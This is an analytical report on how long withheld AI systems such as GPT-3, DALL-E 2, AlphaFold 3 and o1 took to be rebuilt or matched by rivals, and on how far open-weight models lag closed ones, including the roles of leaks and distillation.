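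If six months is about right, DeepMind would have needed roughly 13 months instead of seven to build Gopher had OpenAI said nothing about GPT-3. Publishing the weights and code as well would probably not have helped DeepMind finish much sooner. By announcing GPT-3 but withholding the model, OpenAI may have shortened its lead over its strongest rival, even as it kept the model from people with less money.

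### Did delaying the papers help?

The same reasoning suggests that a developer can slow its rivals by postponing the announcement. Cottier guessed that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 around October 2019, seven months before the paper came out. Testing the model and writing the paper should have taken about three months, leaving a delay of four months. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company had delayed the paper on purpose because of concerns about advanced AI, but added, "it's months, it doesn't really count". DeepMind waited 12 months to publish its paper on Gopher, and by Cottier's estimate could have published it nine months sooner.

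Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed the spread of GPT-3-like models significantly, though he did not estimate by how much. His case is stronger for GPT-3. If news of the model prompted other laboratories to act, they would have acted sooner had it come four months earlier. OpenAI risked being beaten to publication by waiting, but no other developer published first. Naver's announcement came a year after OpenAI's.

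For Gopher, he points to the new information in DeepMind's paper about training large models. By December 2021, however, Naver, AI21 Labs and the Chinese company Inspur had all announced models of around GPT-3's size. Gopher's delay may have withheld some useful technical detail from these developers, but it cannot have hidden the basic idea that such models worked. It is also unclear how much of the delay was for safety. Irving told Cottier that DeepMind withheld Gopher's weights, code and data to limit the spread of things that could cause harm, but Cottier only supposed that it delayed the paper for the same reason.

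These delays also affect the lag. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind was about 14 months if counted from the end of GPT-3's training, twice as long as if counted from the announcement.

### How GPT-3's capability spread without copying

Only two groups are known to have set out to replicate GPT-3, and only one of them, Meta, produced a model of the same size. Nine other GPT-3-like models appeared before Meta's. Cottier attributes all of them to incremental research, in which a developer makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result. Gopher and PaLM were larger than GPT-3. AI21 Labs gave Jurassic-1-Jumbo a bigger vocabulary, and DeepMind later trained Chinchilla with a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of training text. Naver, Inspur and Baidu built models for Korean or Chinese.

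These developers could probably have made a close copy but had little reason to. Researchers get more credit for a new result than for repeating an old one, and a company may want a model that works in its customers' language. Several companies matched GPT-3 during the almost two years before the first replica appeared, so counting only replicas would overstate how long it went unmatched.

None of these nine models had widely available weights. Until May 2022, the capability therefore spread among well-funded companies that kept their models closed, both for commercial reasons and out of concern about misuse. Once DeepMind had Gopher, OpenAI's restraint alone could not have kept GPT-3's abilities from the public. As with Grover in 2019, the wait for a downloadable model lasted as long as it did partly because the groups that caught up also withheld their models.

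Meta and BigScience built public alternatives to GPT-3 because they objected to its secrecy. Both argued that closed models prevented outside researchers from studying how the technology worked and what was wrong with it. EleutherAI had made a similar case, and Black and colleagues wrote that keeping weights private was not enough to prevent misuse and mainly held back researchers outside a few organisations. Because the secrecy gave all three groups a reason to build their own models, it is even harder to say when a downloadable model would have appeared if OpenAI had acted differently.

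## How quickly were other withheld AI systems rebuilt?

The public waited about two years for a downloadable model like GPT-3, but outsiders matched several other withheld systems within four to seven months. These systems include image generators, models that predict the shapes of molecules, and models that reason through mathematical problems. Some of these rebuilds matched the original only on particular tests, though, and others took years or never fully matched the original.

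### Image generators

On 6 April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which draws a picture from a written description. It published a paper on the method but withheld the weights, and at first let only a small group of trusted users try the model. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), these users had made over 3 million images by mid-May, when the company began admitting up to 1,000 more people a week. OpenAI began a wider trial in July.

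Google announced a comparable model, Imagen, on 23 May. DALL-E 2 and Imagen are both diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes how Imagen first turns the description into numbers, using a language model trained only on text. It then generates a picture of 64 by 64 pixels and enlarges it in two stages to 1,024 by 1,024. On a common test of how far generated images differ statistically from real photographs (lower is better), Imagen scored 7.27 and DALL-E 2 scored 10.39. Google published the design and many of the training settings, including the number of chips, but withheld the code and weights.

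Imagen appeared less than seven weeks after DALL-E 2, which was hardly enough time for Google to build it in response, and Saharia and colleagues called the two projects concurrent. OpenAI's secrecy therefore delayed Google very little, if at all.

The startup Stability AI released the first downloadable model of this class, Stable Diffusion. It gave the model to researchers first, then published the code and weights on 22 August, according to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022). That was four and a half months after DALL-E 2 was announced and three months after Imagen was. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* put the memory requirement at 6.9 gigabytes. Many gaming computers had that much, so their owners could run the model the day it became available to download. Stability AI included a filter for unwanted images but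 told users that they could easily adjust it.

Stable Diffusion was slightly worse than DALL-E 2 at following instructions. For *Human Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models on a Multi-Task Benchmark* (2022), twenty students rated pictures from both. DALL-E 2 scored 65.7% to Stable Diffusion's 54.4% on drawing the right number of objects and 81.7% to 70.2% on faces, while the two were about equal on shapes. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) compared 26 models and singled out DALL-E 2 for matching the description and Openjourney, a modified version of Stable Diffusion, for the look of its pictures. The comparison left out Imagen because the team could not access it.

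Stability AI's collaborators already had most of what they needed before OpenAI announced anything. The *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich, who built on their earlier work on latent diffusion. They and their co-authors had published that method in December 2021. A latent diffusion model removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, which takes much less computation than working on the full-size picture. To process text descriptions, Stable Diffusion used CLIP, a model whose weights OpenAI had released. Access to OpenAI's code might have saved the team some time, but their design was different. As with GPT-2, withholding the weights caused the whole delay only for people who could not train a model themselves.

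### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

Biologists need to know a protein's three-dimensional shape to understand what the protein does, but measuring that shape in a laboratory is slow. In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes far more accurately than any rival at CASP14, a contest to predict shapes that the organisers have not yet made public. DeepMind outlined its method at the accompanying conference but did not publish the paper or code until 15 July 2021.

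A team led from the University of Washington tried to match DeepMind's accuracy from the outline it had presented. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five ideas the team learned from the presentation, including adjusting the positions of atoms directly instead of first predicting the distances between them. "In the absence of a published method", the team tried many ways of connecting the parts of the network. Their best design, RoseTTAFold, processed the amino-acid sequence, the distances and the three-dimensional positions together and passed information between them.

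RoseTTAFold entered a continuous blind test on 15 May 2021, five and a half months after CASP14. Over the next five weeks it beat every other server on 69 medium and hard proteins, but AlphaFold 2 did not take part. On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold was clearly better than the other entries but not as good as AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues suggested that their limited hardware might explain the gap. DeepMind had reported running several graphics processors for days to make one prediction, while RoseTTAFold needed an hour and a half for a database search and then about ten minutes on a single gaming graphics card.

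RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold 2 came out on the same day, so the public never had to rely on RoseTTAFold, the weaker of the two. The episode still shows how far a good academic group could get in half a year, starting from a conference talk. *Protein Structure Prediction until CASP15* (2022), a review of the field, judged that DeepMind's public description had strongly inspired RoseTTAFold's design.

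According to the same review, OpenFold and UniFold, two close copies of AlphaFold 2, appeared roughly a year after DeepMind published its code. Their developers took longer than Baek and colleagues despite having much more information. Most biologists could use DeepMind's own program, so they had little reason to want a copy quickly.

### AlphaFold 3 and the race to rebuild it

AlphaFold 3 can predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Google DeepMind described it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. DeepMind withheld the code and weights but offered a free website for non-commercial use. The supplement to the paper, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, contained network diagrams, training settings and pseudocode, which sets out a program's steps for people to read but cannot be run by a computer.

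Within days, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues complained in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that the AlphaFold 3 website allowed only ten predictions a day and did not accept new drug-like molecules, although the AlphaFold 3 paper claimed success with these. They expected that turning the pseudocode into working software would take "months of effort". One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. After more than 500 people had signed the letter, DeepMind promised to release the model, including the weights, for academic use within six months. The letter eventually had more than 1,000 signatures, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*.

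It is doubtful that DeepMind withheld AlphaFold 3 for safety. *Nature*'s editor, Magdalena Skipper, defended the journal in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) by listing biosecurity among the things it considers when authors do not share code. But DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as its reason, according to an opinion piece in Undark. A commercial motive is at least as likely, because DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs, helped write the paper.

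DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 code on 11 November 2024, six months after the paper. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, noted that the licence ruled out commercial use and that researchers had to apply for the weights and wait two or three days for approval. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) notes that the weights are still available only from Google DeepMind.

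Two groups released rebuilds before DeepMind published its code. The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 for non-commercial use in August 2024. On 9 September, four months after the *Nature* paper, the startup Chai Discovery released the weights of Chai-1. It initially limited the download to non-commercial use but later lifted that restriction. Drug companies could use its website for free from the start. Chai Discovery's *Introducing Chai-1* (2024) describes the model as the product of "a few months of intense work".

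Researchers at MIT followed with Boltz-1 on 20 November, nine days after DeepMind's code release (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2024, *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*). They began by reproducing AlphaFold 3 from its supplement, then changed parts they thought were mistaken or inefficient, such as the order of operations in some layers. They trained Boltz-1 for 68,000 steps of 128 examples each. DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 3 for nearly 150,000 steps of 256 examples each, which took about four times as much computing. The MIT team published everything, including the training code, under a licence that allows commercial use.

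Rebuilding was easier because earlier groups had published their own work. For much of Boltz-1's training, half of the examples came from a set of about 270,000 predicted structures that the OpenFold project had released. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used several of OpenFold's software components in its own rebuild, Protenix, first released in late 2024. Cottier had found the same pattern after GPT-3, when developers used code and data published by others in place of what OpenAI withheld.

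DeepMind's restrictions also gave people a reason to build an alternative. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures* says the restrictions "kicked off a global race" to produce a version that companies could use. Four groups rebuilt AlphaFold 3 in under seven months, while close copies of the freely available AlphaFold 2 took about a year. The later teams were faster partly because they had better tools to start from. Even so, withholding AlphaFold 3 probably led researchers to put effort into rebuilding it that they would otherwise have put into using it.

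### Did the rebuilds equal AlphaFold 3?

Rebuild times vary widely by task under Commey's standard, which is an adequate substitute for a specified task. Chai Discovery tested its model, Chai-1, on PoseBusters, a set of 428 cases in which a program must place a small molecule correctly against a protein. Chai-1 succeeded in 77% of cases and AlphaFold 3 in 76%. Researchers studying how drugs bind to proteins therefore waited about four months for a downloadable substitute.

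The evidence for Boltz-1 was less direct at first. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing Boltz-1* found that it did as well as Chai-1 and concluded that it "therefore" matched AlphaFold 3. That inference works only if Chai-1 is as good as AlphaFold 3 on every task.

MIT's Boltz-1 was not as good as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, which matters for designing treatments. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* gave three models the same number of attempts on three kinds of immune-system complex, and AlphaFold 3 generally did best on each. AlphaFold 3 was also well ahead on antibodies in a separate test, FoldBench. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* reports that it predicted an acceptable arrangement in 47.9% of cases. MIT's next version, Boltz-2, did not catch up entirely. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding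 prediction* ranks it slightly below AlphaFold 3, and *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) also found AlphaFold 3 better at predicting structures.

A rebuild that was better than AlphaFold 3 overall took 21 months. On 5 February 2026 ByteDance released Protenix-v1, which it called the first fully open model to outperform AlphaFold 3 across varied tests under comparable conditions. Protenix-v1 had the same training data cut-off date and computing budget per prediction as AlphaFold 3, and a network of similar size. Tamarind Bio, a company that runs such models for biologists, wrote in *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* that many earlier claims to have matched AlphaFold 3 had failed independent tests. But Tamarind's own tests in 2026 confirmed that three newer models, including Protenix-v2, were better than AlphaFold 3.

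The OpenFold team was much slower than Chai Discovery or MIT. In late 2024, BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source* predicted that the team would release OpenFold3 by the end of the year. The team released a preview in late October 2025, more than 17 months after the *Nature* paper (SynBioBeta, *OpenFold Consortium Unveils Preview OpenFold3*, 2025). This may be partly because it had set itself a harder task. Drug Discovery Online's *From The Editor* (2025) quotes its goal of a "bitwise reproduction", meaning a copy that behaves exactly like the original, whereas Wohlwend and colleagues could change whatever they liked.

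### Reasoning models and the mathematics olympiad

OpenAI disclosed much less about o1, a language model that writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. When it released a preview on 12 September 2024, the company said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is trained to repeat what led to the successful ones. It also showed that o1 improved with more training and when it spent longer on each answer. OpenAI withheld the weights and the details of the training, and showed customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. It cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full reasoning, which rivals could have used to train their own models.

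DeepSeek released the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months later. R1 scored about as well on standard mathematics and programming tests as the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts R1's cost at a thirtieth of o1's. DeepSeek also published its method, which was to give an existing language model problems with answers that a program could check, such as mathematics questions, and reward the model for getting them right. Few people could run the full R1 at home, since it had 671 billion weights, but DeepSeek released smaller, weaker versions on the same day.

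Secrecy can have caused only part of that four-month lag. DeepSeek showed a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, so it had probably started similar work before the announcement. The lag was also only slightly longer than the average of about three months that Epoch AI later found for open-weight models.

OpenAI withheld even more in July 2025. It announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which is enough for a gold medal. OpenAI published the solutions but not the method, and did not plan to release a model that strong for several months. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score. Since nobody could train such a model in two days, Google DeepMind had almost certainly matched OpenAI's result before OpenAI announced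 it.

The wait for a downloadable model was again a little over four months. On 27 November DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which also solved five of the six problems. That score is weaker evidence of a match than an equal score under contest conditions, because the problems and their solutions had been public since July. A program can check a numerical answer but cannot easily judge a written proof, so DeepSeek first trained a model to grade proofs and then used its grades to train the model that writes the proofs.

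### A leak that ended the wait in a week

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, and they spread through file-sharing networks. The copies worked exactly as well as the original, so nobody had to rebuild the models. By mid-March hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops.

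The Grover team had lent out its largest model in 2019 without a known leak. Meta gave LLaMA to many more recipients, any of whom could leak it. A developer can avoid this risk by keeping a model on its own or a partner's servers and letting selected users work with it there, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. After the LLaMA leak, people who ignored Meta's licence could use the model however they liked, but companies that respected the licence still could not use it in their products.

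### Slow and partial rebuilds

DeepMind published the method behind AlphaZero in December 2017 but never released the program. AlphaZero taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors just to generate the games. A volunteer project, Leela Chess Zero, tried to do the same for chess using its supporters' home computers. In May 2019, 17 months after DeepMind's paper, Leela Chess Zero beat Stockfish, then the leading conventional chess program, in the final of a major computer championship. It is hard to say when it became as strong as AlphaZero, because outsiders could never play the two against each other.

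Facebook rebuilt the Go part of AlphaZero much faster. It ran about 2,000 graphics processors for two weeks and released the program, ELF OpenGo, in May 2018, five months after DeepMind's paper. Both groups had read the same paper, and they differed mainly in the hardware they could use.

AlphaStar, another DeepMind system, took even longer to rebuild. In October 2019 DeepMind reported that it ranked above 99.8% of active human players of the video game StarCraft II and could play all three of the game's races, which need different strategies. DeepMind described its training in detail but did not release the weights of the finished players. The best-known open attempt to match it, a Chinese project called DI-star, took about two years to produce a strong player, and its public version could play only one of the three races.

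| Withheld system | What the developer published | What it withheld | Who matched it | How closely | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, December 2017 | method | code, weights | ELF OpenGo | Go only, no direct test | 5 |
| AlphaZero | as above | as above | Leela Chess Zero | chess only, no direct test | about 17 |
| AlphaStar, October 2019 | method | weights | DI-star | one race of three | about 24 |
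| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | outline | paper and code, until July 2021 | RoseTTAFold | less accurate | 5½ |
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | method | weights | Imagen (closed) | better on a standard test | 1½ |
| DALL-E 2 | as above | as above | Stable Diffusion | slightly worse | 4½ |
| Imagen, May 2022 | method | code, weights | Stable Diffusion | not clear | 3 |
| LLaMA, February 2023 | method | weights, except from approved researchers | leak | identical | ¼ |
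| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | pseudocode, settings, limited website | code and weights, until November 2024 | HelixFold3 | most functions | 3–4 |
| AlphaFold 3 | as above | as above | Chai-1 | equal on small molecules, worse on antibodies | 4 |
| AlphaFold 3 | as above | as above | Boltz-1 | similar overall, worse on antibodies | 6½ |
| AlphaFold 3 | as above | as above | OpenFold3 | unfinished preview | 17½ |
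| AlphaFold 3 | as above | as above | Protenix-v1 | better | 21 |
| o1, September 2024 | scores, general approach | detailed method, weights, full reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | similar on mathematics and programming | 4 |
| OpenAI's olympiad model, July 2025 | score, solutions | method, weights, access | Google DeepMind (closed) | same score | under ¼ |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | as above | as above | DeepSeekMath-V2 | same number of problems, after the contest | 4 |

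*Months run from the announcement of the withheld version until the rival's release or, for closed models, its announcement. The figure for RoseTTAFold runs to its first blind tests.*

### Why fast rebuilds are easier to find

A list like this probably makes rebuilding look faster than it is, because teams that succeed publish dated announcements that journalists repeat, while teams that give up usually publish nothing. OpenFold3's delay is on record only because people had said publicly when they expected it and the project eventually delivered something.

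Leaving out unfinished projects can distort an average badly. Suppose that developers withhold five systems, that outsiders match three of them after four, four and six months, and that nobody has matched the other two after 24 months. The average of the three finished cases is under five months. But if the two unmatched systems count as 24 months each, which is the least they can turn out to be, the average is

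(4 + 4 + 6 + 24 + 24) / 5 = 12.4 months.

The median of the five values rises only from four months to six, so it is safer to quote while some cases are still open.

Optimistic claims by developers who rebuild a system also make the lags look shorter. Developers choose which test results to announce, and independent researchers may need months to find the tasks on which the rebuilt model is worse, as the antibody results show. The lags look longer when a developer keeps a model that matches the withheld one secret, as DeepMind did with Gopher in the year before announcing it.

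### What separates fast rebuilds from slow ones

A detailed description of the method clearly helps others rebuild a system, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Wohlwend and colleagues could start from AlphaFold 3's pseudocode, whereas Baek and colleagues had only an outline of AlphaFold 2 and did not match its performance. DeepSeek matched o1 in four months knowing little more than OpenAI's general approach, probably because it was already working in the same direction. AlphaStar's developers published a great deal, but there is still no well-known full equivalent that anyone can download.

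The cost of computing had a more consistent effect on how quickly systems were rebuilt. MIT trained Boltz-1 with help from a drug company and the US Department of Energy, using a quarter of the computing that AlphaFold 3 had needed. Facebook's processors finished in two weeks what would have taken volunteers with home computers many months. Among the language models, GPT-3 took the longest to match, and its training cost was also the hardest for outsiders to afford.

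How quickly a team can rebuild a system also depends on whether it can score its own progress. Protein researchers can compare a prediction with thousands of laboratory-measured structures, so they know at once how far behind they are. DeepSeek built such scores into its training. A clear score isn't enough by itself, since chess and StarCraft II have winners and losers, but outsiders still took a long time to rebuild the systems that play them.

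Companies could earn little from programs that win at those games, such as StarCraft II. But drug companies wanted a version of AlphaFold 3 that they could legally use, and five of them joined a project to train OpenFold3 on their private data, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. Image generators and reasoning models also had large markets, which helped their developers raise money for chips and staff.

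There are too few cases to separate these influences properly, and several tend to occur together, since commercial demand also pays for computing. If the pattern holds, a capability that is useful only for causing harm, and that people can test only in a laboratory, should spread more slowly than most systems in the table. By contrast, rivals have good reasons to quickly match a system that finds flaws in software, because a program can often check whether an attack works, and defenders will pay for the same skill that criminals want.

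## How far do downloadable models trail closed ones?

OpenAI published GPT-3's size and training settings, and Cottier's study depended on those details. It published nothing comparable about GPT-4 in March 2023, and the other leading American laboratories have since disclosed similarly little about their best models. Epoch AI's data for a May 2026 comparison include an estimate of training compute for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, but none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

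Some research papers also began to appear later. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish, and had a policy under which it could hold "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. DeepMind had already waited a year to publish its paper on Gopher, before it had this policy.

Withholding has become the default at the leading laboratories, so individual case studies are less useful. Nobody can copy GPT-5.5 the way Meta copied GPT-3, because outsiders don't know its design. Researchers instead measure how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, and average that lag over a long period. This also avoids the bias towards successful rebuilds in case studies.

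### How to compute a lag

The usual measure of the lag is the time between an open-weight model's release and that of the first closed model to score at least as high on the same test. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated this lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days.

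The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when its lag was 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points, and nobody knows how long an open-weight model will take to reach that score.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), distinguishes backward-looking gaps from forward-looking ones. A backward-looking gap, such as Raschka's 93 days, is how long ago closed models matched today's best open-weight model. A forward-looking gap is how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model. A developer deciding whether to withhold a new model wants to know the forward-looking gap, but can only forecast it.

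An open-weight model's measured lag depends on which closed model it is compared with. Raschka found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. But TIME, citing a study by Epoch AI, reported that the same model had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Both figures can be right, because Llama 3.1 matched a level that closed models had first reached 71 days earlier, with OpenAI's release of GPT-4o, and also passed the much older original GPT-4. A strong open-weight model often overtakes several closed models at once. The release-day figure counts only the newest of them, so it gives the shortest lag.

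### The estimates since 2024

Epoch AI's 2024 study, led by Cottier, found that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, using a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. The ECI statistically estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, so models can be compared even if they were not all tested on the same benchmarks. The average gap was about 7 ECI points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

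Much of the difference between the two studies' estimates, about a year and three months, must come from their methods rather than from a fall in the lag. The three-month figure is an average over January 2023 to October 2025, which includes the period when the earlier study found a lag of about a year.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months and 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11 points) over the first five months of 2026. It measured the lag for each day by finding the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To test significance, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and it counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous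 to open-weight models, and the average lag rose to six months when Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher.

A separate comparison in 2026 used 17 benchmarks and about 110 measurements. The researchers divided each benchmark into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each step. The lag was roughly four to six months on the nine benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on the eight with private questions.

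These figures all measure the lag until people can download a comparable model. As for the lag until they can run one on consumer hardware, Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best closed ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

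Later estimates have mostly stayed within this range. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues in favour of open models, put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. In September 2026 Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

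| Source | Date | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, reported by TIME | 2024 | best open-weight and closed models | about 12 months |
| Epoch AI | August 2025 | models that run on one gaming card | 6–12 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
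| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | public questions | 4–6 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | private questions | 8–10 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | length of tasks completed | about 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |

### Why the estimates differ

Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark by training it on very similar tasks or by leaving the benchmark's questions in the training data. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively to public benchmarks.

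*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On a public test of fixing software faults, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On a private test that CAISI had written, which involved rewriting programs in another language, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. The two tests measure different skills, so tuning for the public test may not fully explain the wider gap on the private one. But Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's capability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker on the private test than the older Opus 4.6.

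Private benchmarks can make the lag look too long. To protect the questions, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores. Closed developers may also have seen some of the supposedly private questions. The true lag for general use may therefore lie between the public and private estimates, but it could be longer than both if developers of open-weight models focus on the kinds of tasks found in benchmarks.

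The choice of index matters about as much. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to match GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, and calculated a lag of 3.4 months. CAISI's own tests put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. For Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score.

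Tasks for AI agents and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, by scaling01's count, and Kimi K3 was good at programming. It was much weaker at the hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath, where it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model that was then seven months old. An average over many skills could therefore badly mislead a developer worried about the spread of one particular skill.

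Closed developers also have unreleased models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. Open-weight models took 16 months to match GPT-4 after its release, or about 23 months counting from the end of training.

Holding back a finished closed model can make the lag of downloadable models look shorter than it is. Scaling01 suspected that something like this explained Kimi K3's apparent success in July 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be holding back their strongest models.

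These differences also make it hard to tell whether open-weight models are catching up. Cloutier and colleagues argue that they are, and that each generation takes half as long to match as the one before. By their count, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the current generation. But they found that GPT-5.2, from the same generation, took six months to match, so the halving depends partly on which model is chosen to mark the start of a generation. They also say they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests.

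By contrast, the researchers who compared 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since. By yaroslavvb's figures, the gap was widest, at 9.8 months, only weeks earlier, when DeepSeek released V3. The lag can jump by several months from one model to the next, so a trend drawn through a few releases is unreliable. In June 2026 the company Doubleword extended such a trend in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) and projected that the gap would close on that date, though it cautioned that it had used only one benchmark. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on 3 December.

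### Does distillation keep the lag short?

Developers of open-weight models have stayed within months of the leaders despite having far less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Distillation could be one reason they keep up.

To distil a closed model, a developer sends it many questions, often through the model's ordinary paid service, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer never obtains the closed model's weights and doesn't need to know how the model works. Distillation originally meant training on the probabilities that the stronger model assigned to every possible output, which carry more information than the answers alone.

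Early in 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's answers. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) if each exchange contained about 10,000. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil its own R1 model into smaller ones.

OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025. When *Nature* published the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that some of the web pages they had used to train its base model contained text written by other AI systems. Outsiders have looked for signs of distillation by comparing the words different models overuse. These comparisons could mean DeepSeek first used text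 from OpenAI's models and later from Google's, but Epoch AI was unsure how much weight to give them.

DeepSeek's smaller models give some idea of how much distillation can achieve. R1 scored 97.3% on a set of mathematics problems and 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 94.3% and 62.1%. One with 1.5 billion scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science. A small model can apparently learn a narrow skill much more easily than broad knowledge.

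Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer come close to the leaders' general abilities with several times less compute, but not with ten times less. The developer probably still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to produce a good reasoning model. Scaling01 points out that Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, which might be due to distillation. But it is also easier to repeat what others have done than to do it first, so the faster improvement is only weak evidence of distillation's effect.

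If distillation does shorten the lag, it is an important way for capabilities to spread even when developers keep their methods and weights secret. A developer can prevent distillation by restricting who may use the model, but it then loses most of its customers.

### What can an average lag tell us about secrecy?

For people who can run a model but not train one, the whole lag counts as delay caused by withholding weights, as it did with GPT-2 and GPT-3. They typically waited between three and ten months, according to estimates made since late 2025.

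For companies that train their own models, we can learn little from the average lag about the effect of secret methods. Epoch AI points out that a rival that instantly understood every new method would still need to train a new model, which might take three months. If so, secrecy would account for about one month of a four-month lag, or six months of a nine-month lag. This calculation is too simple, because a rival may already be training a similar model when the new one is announced. All the leading laboratories now withhold their methods, so there is no comparable group of open laboratories from which to learn how long catching up would take without secrecy.

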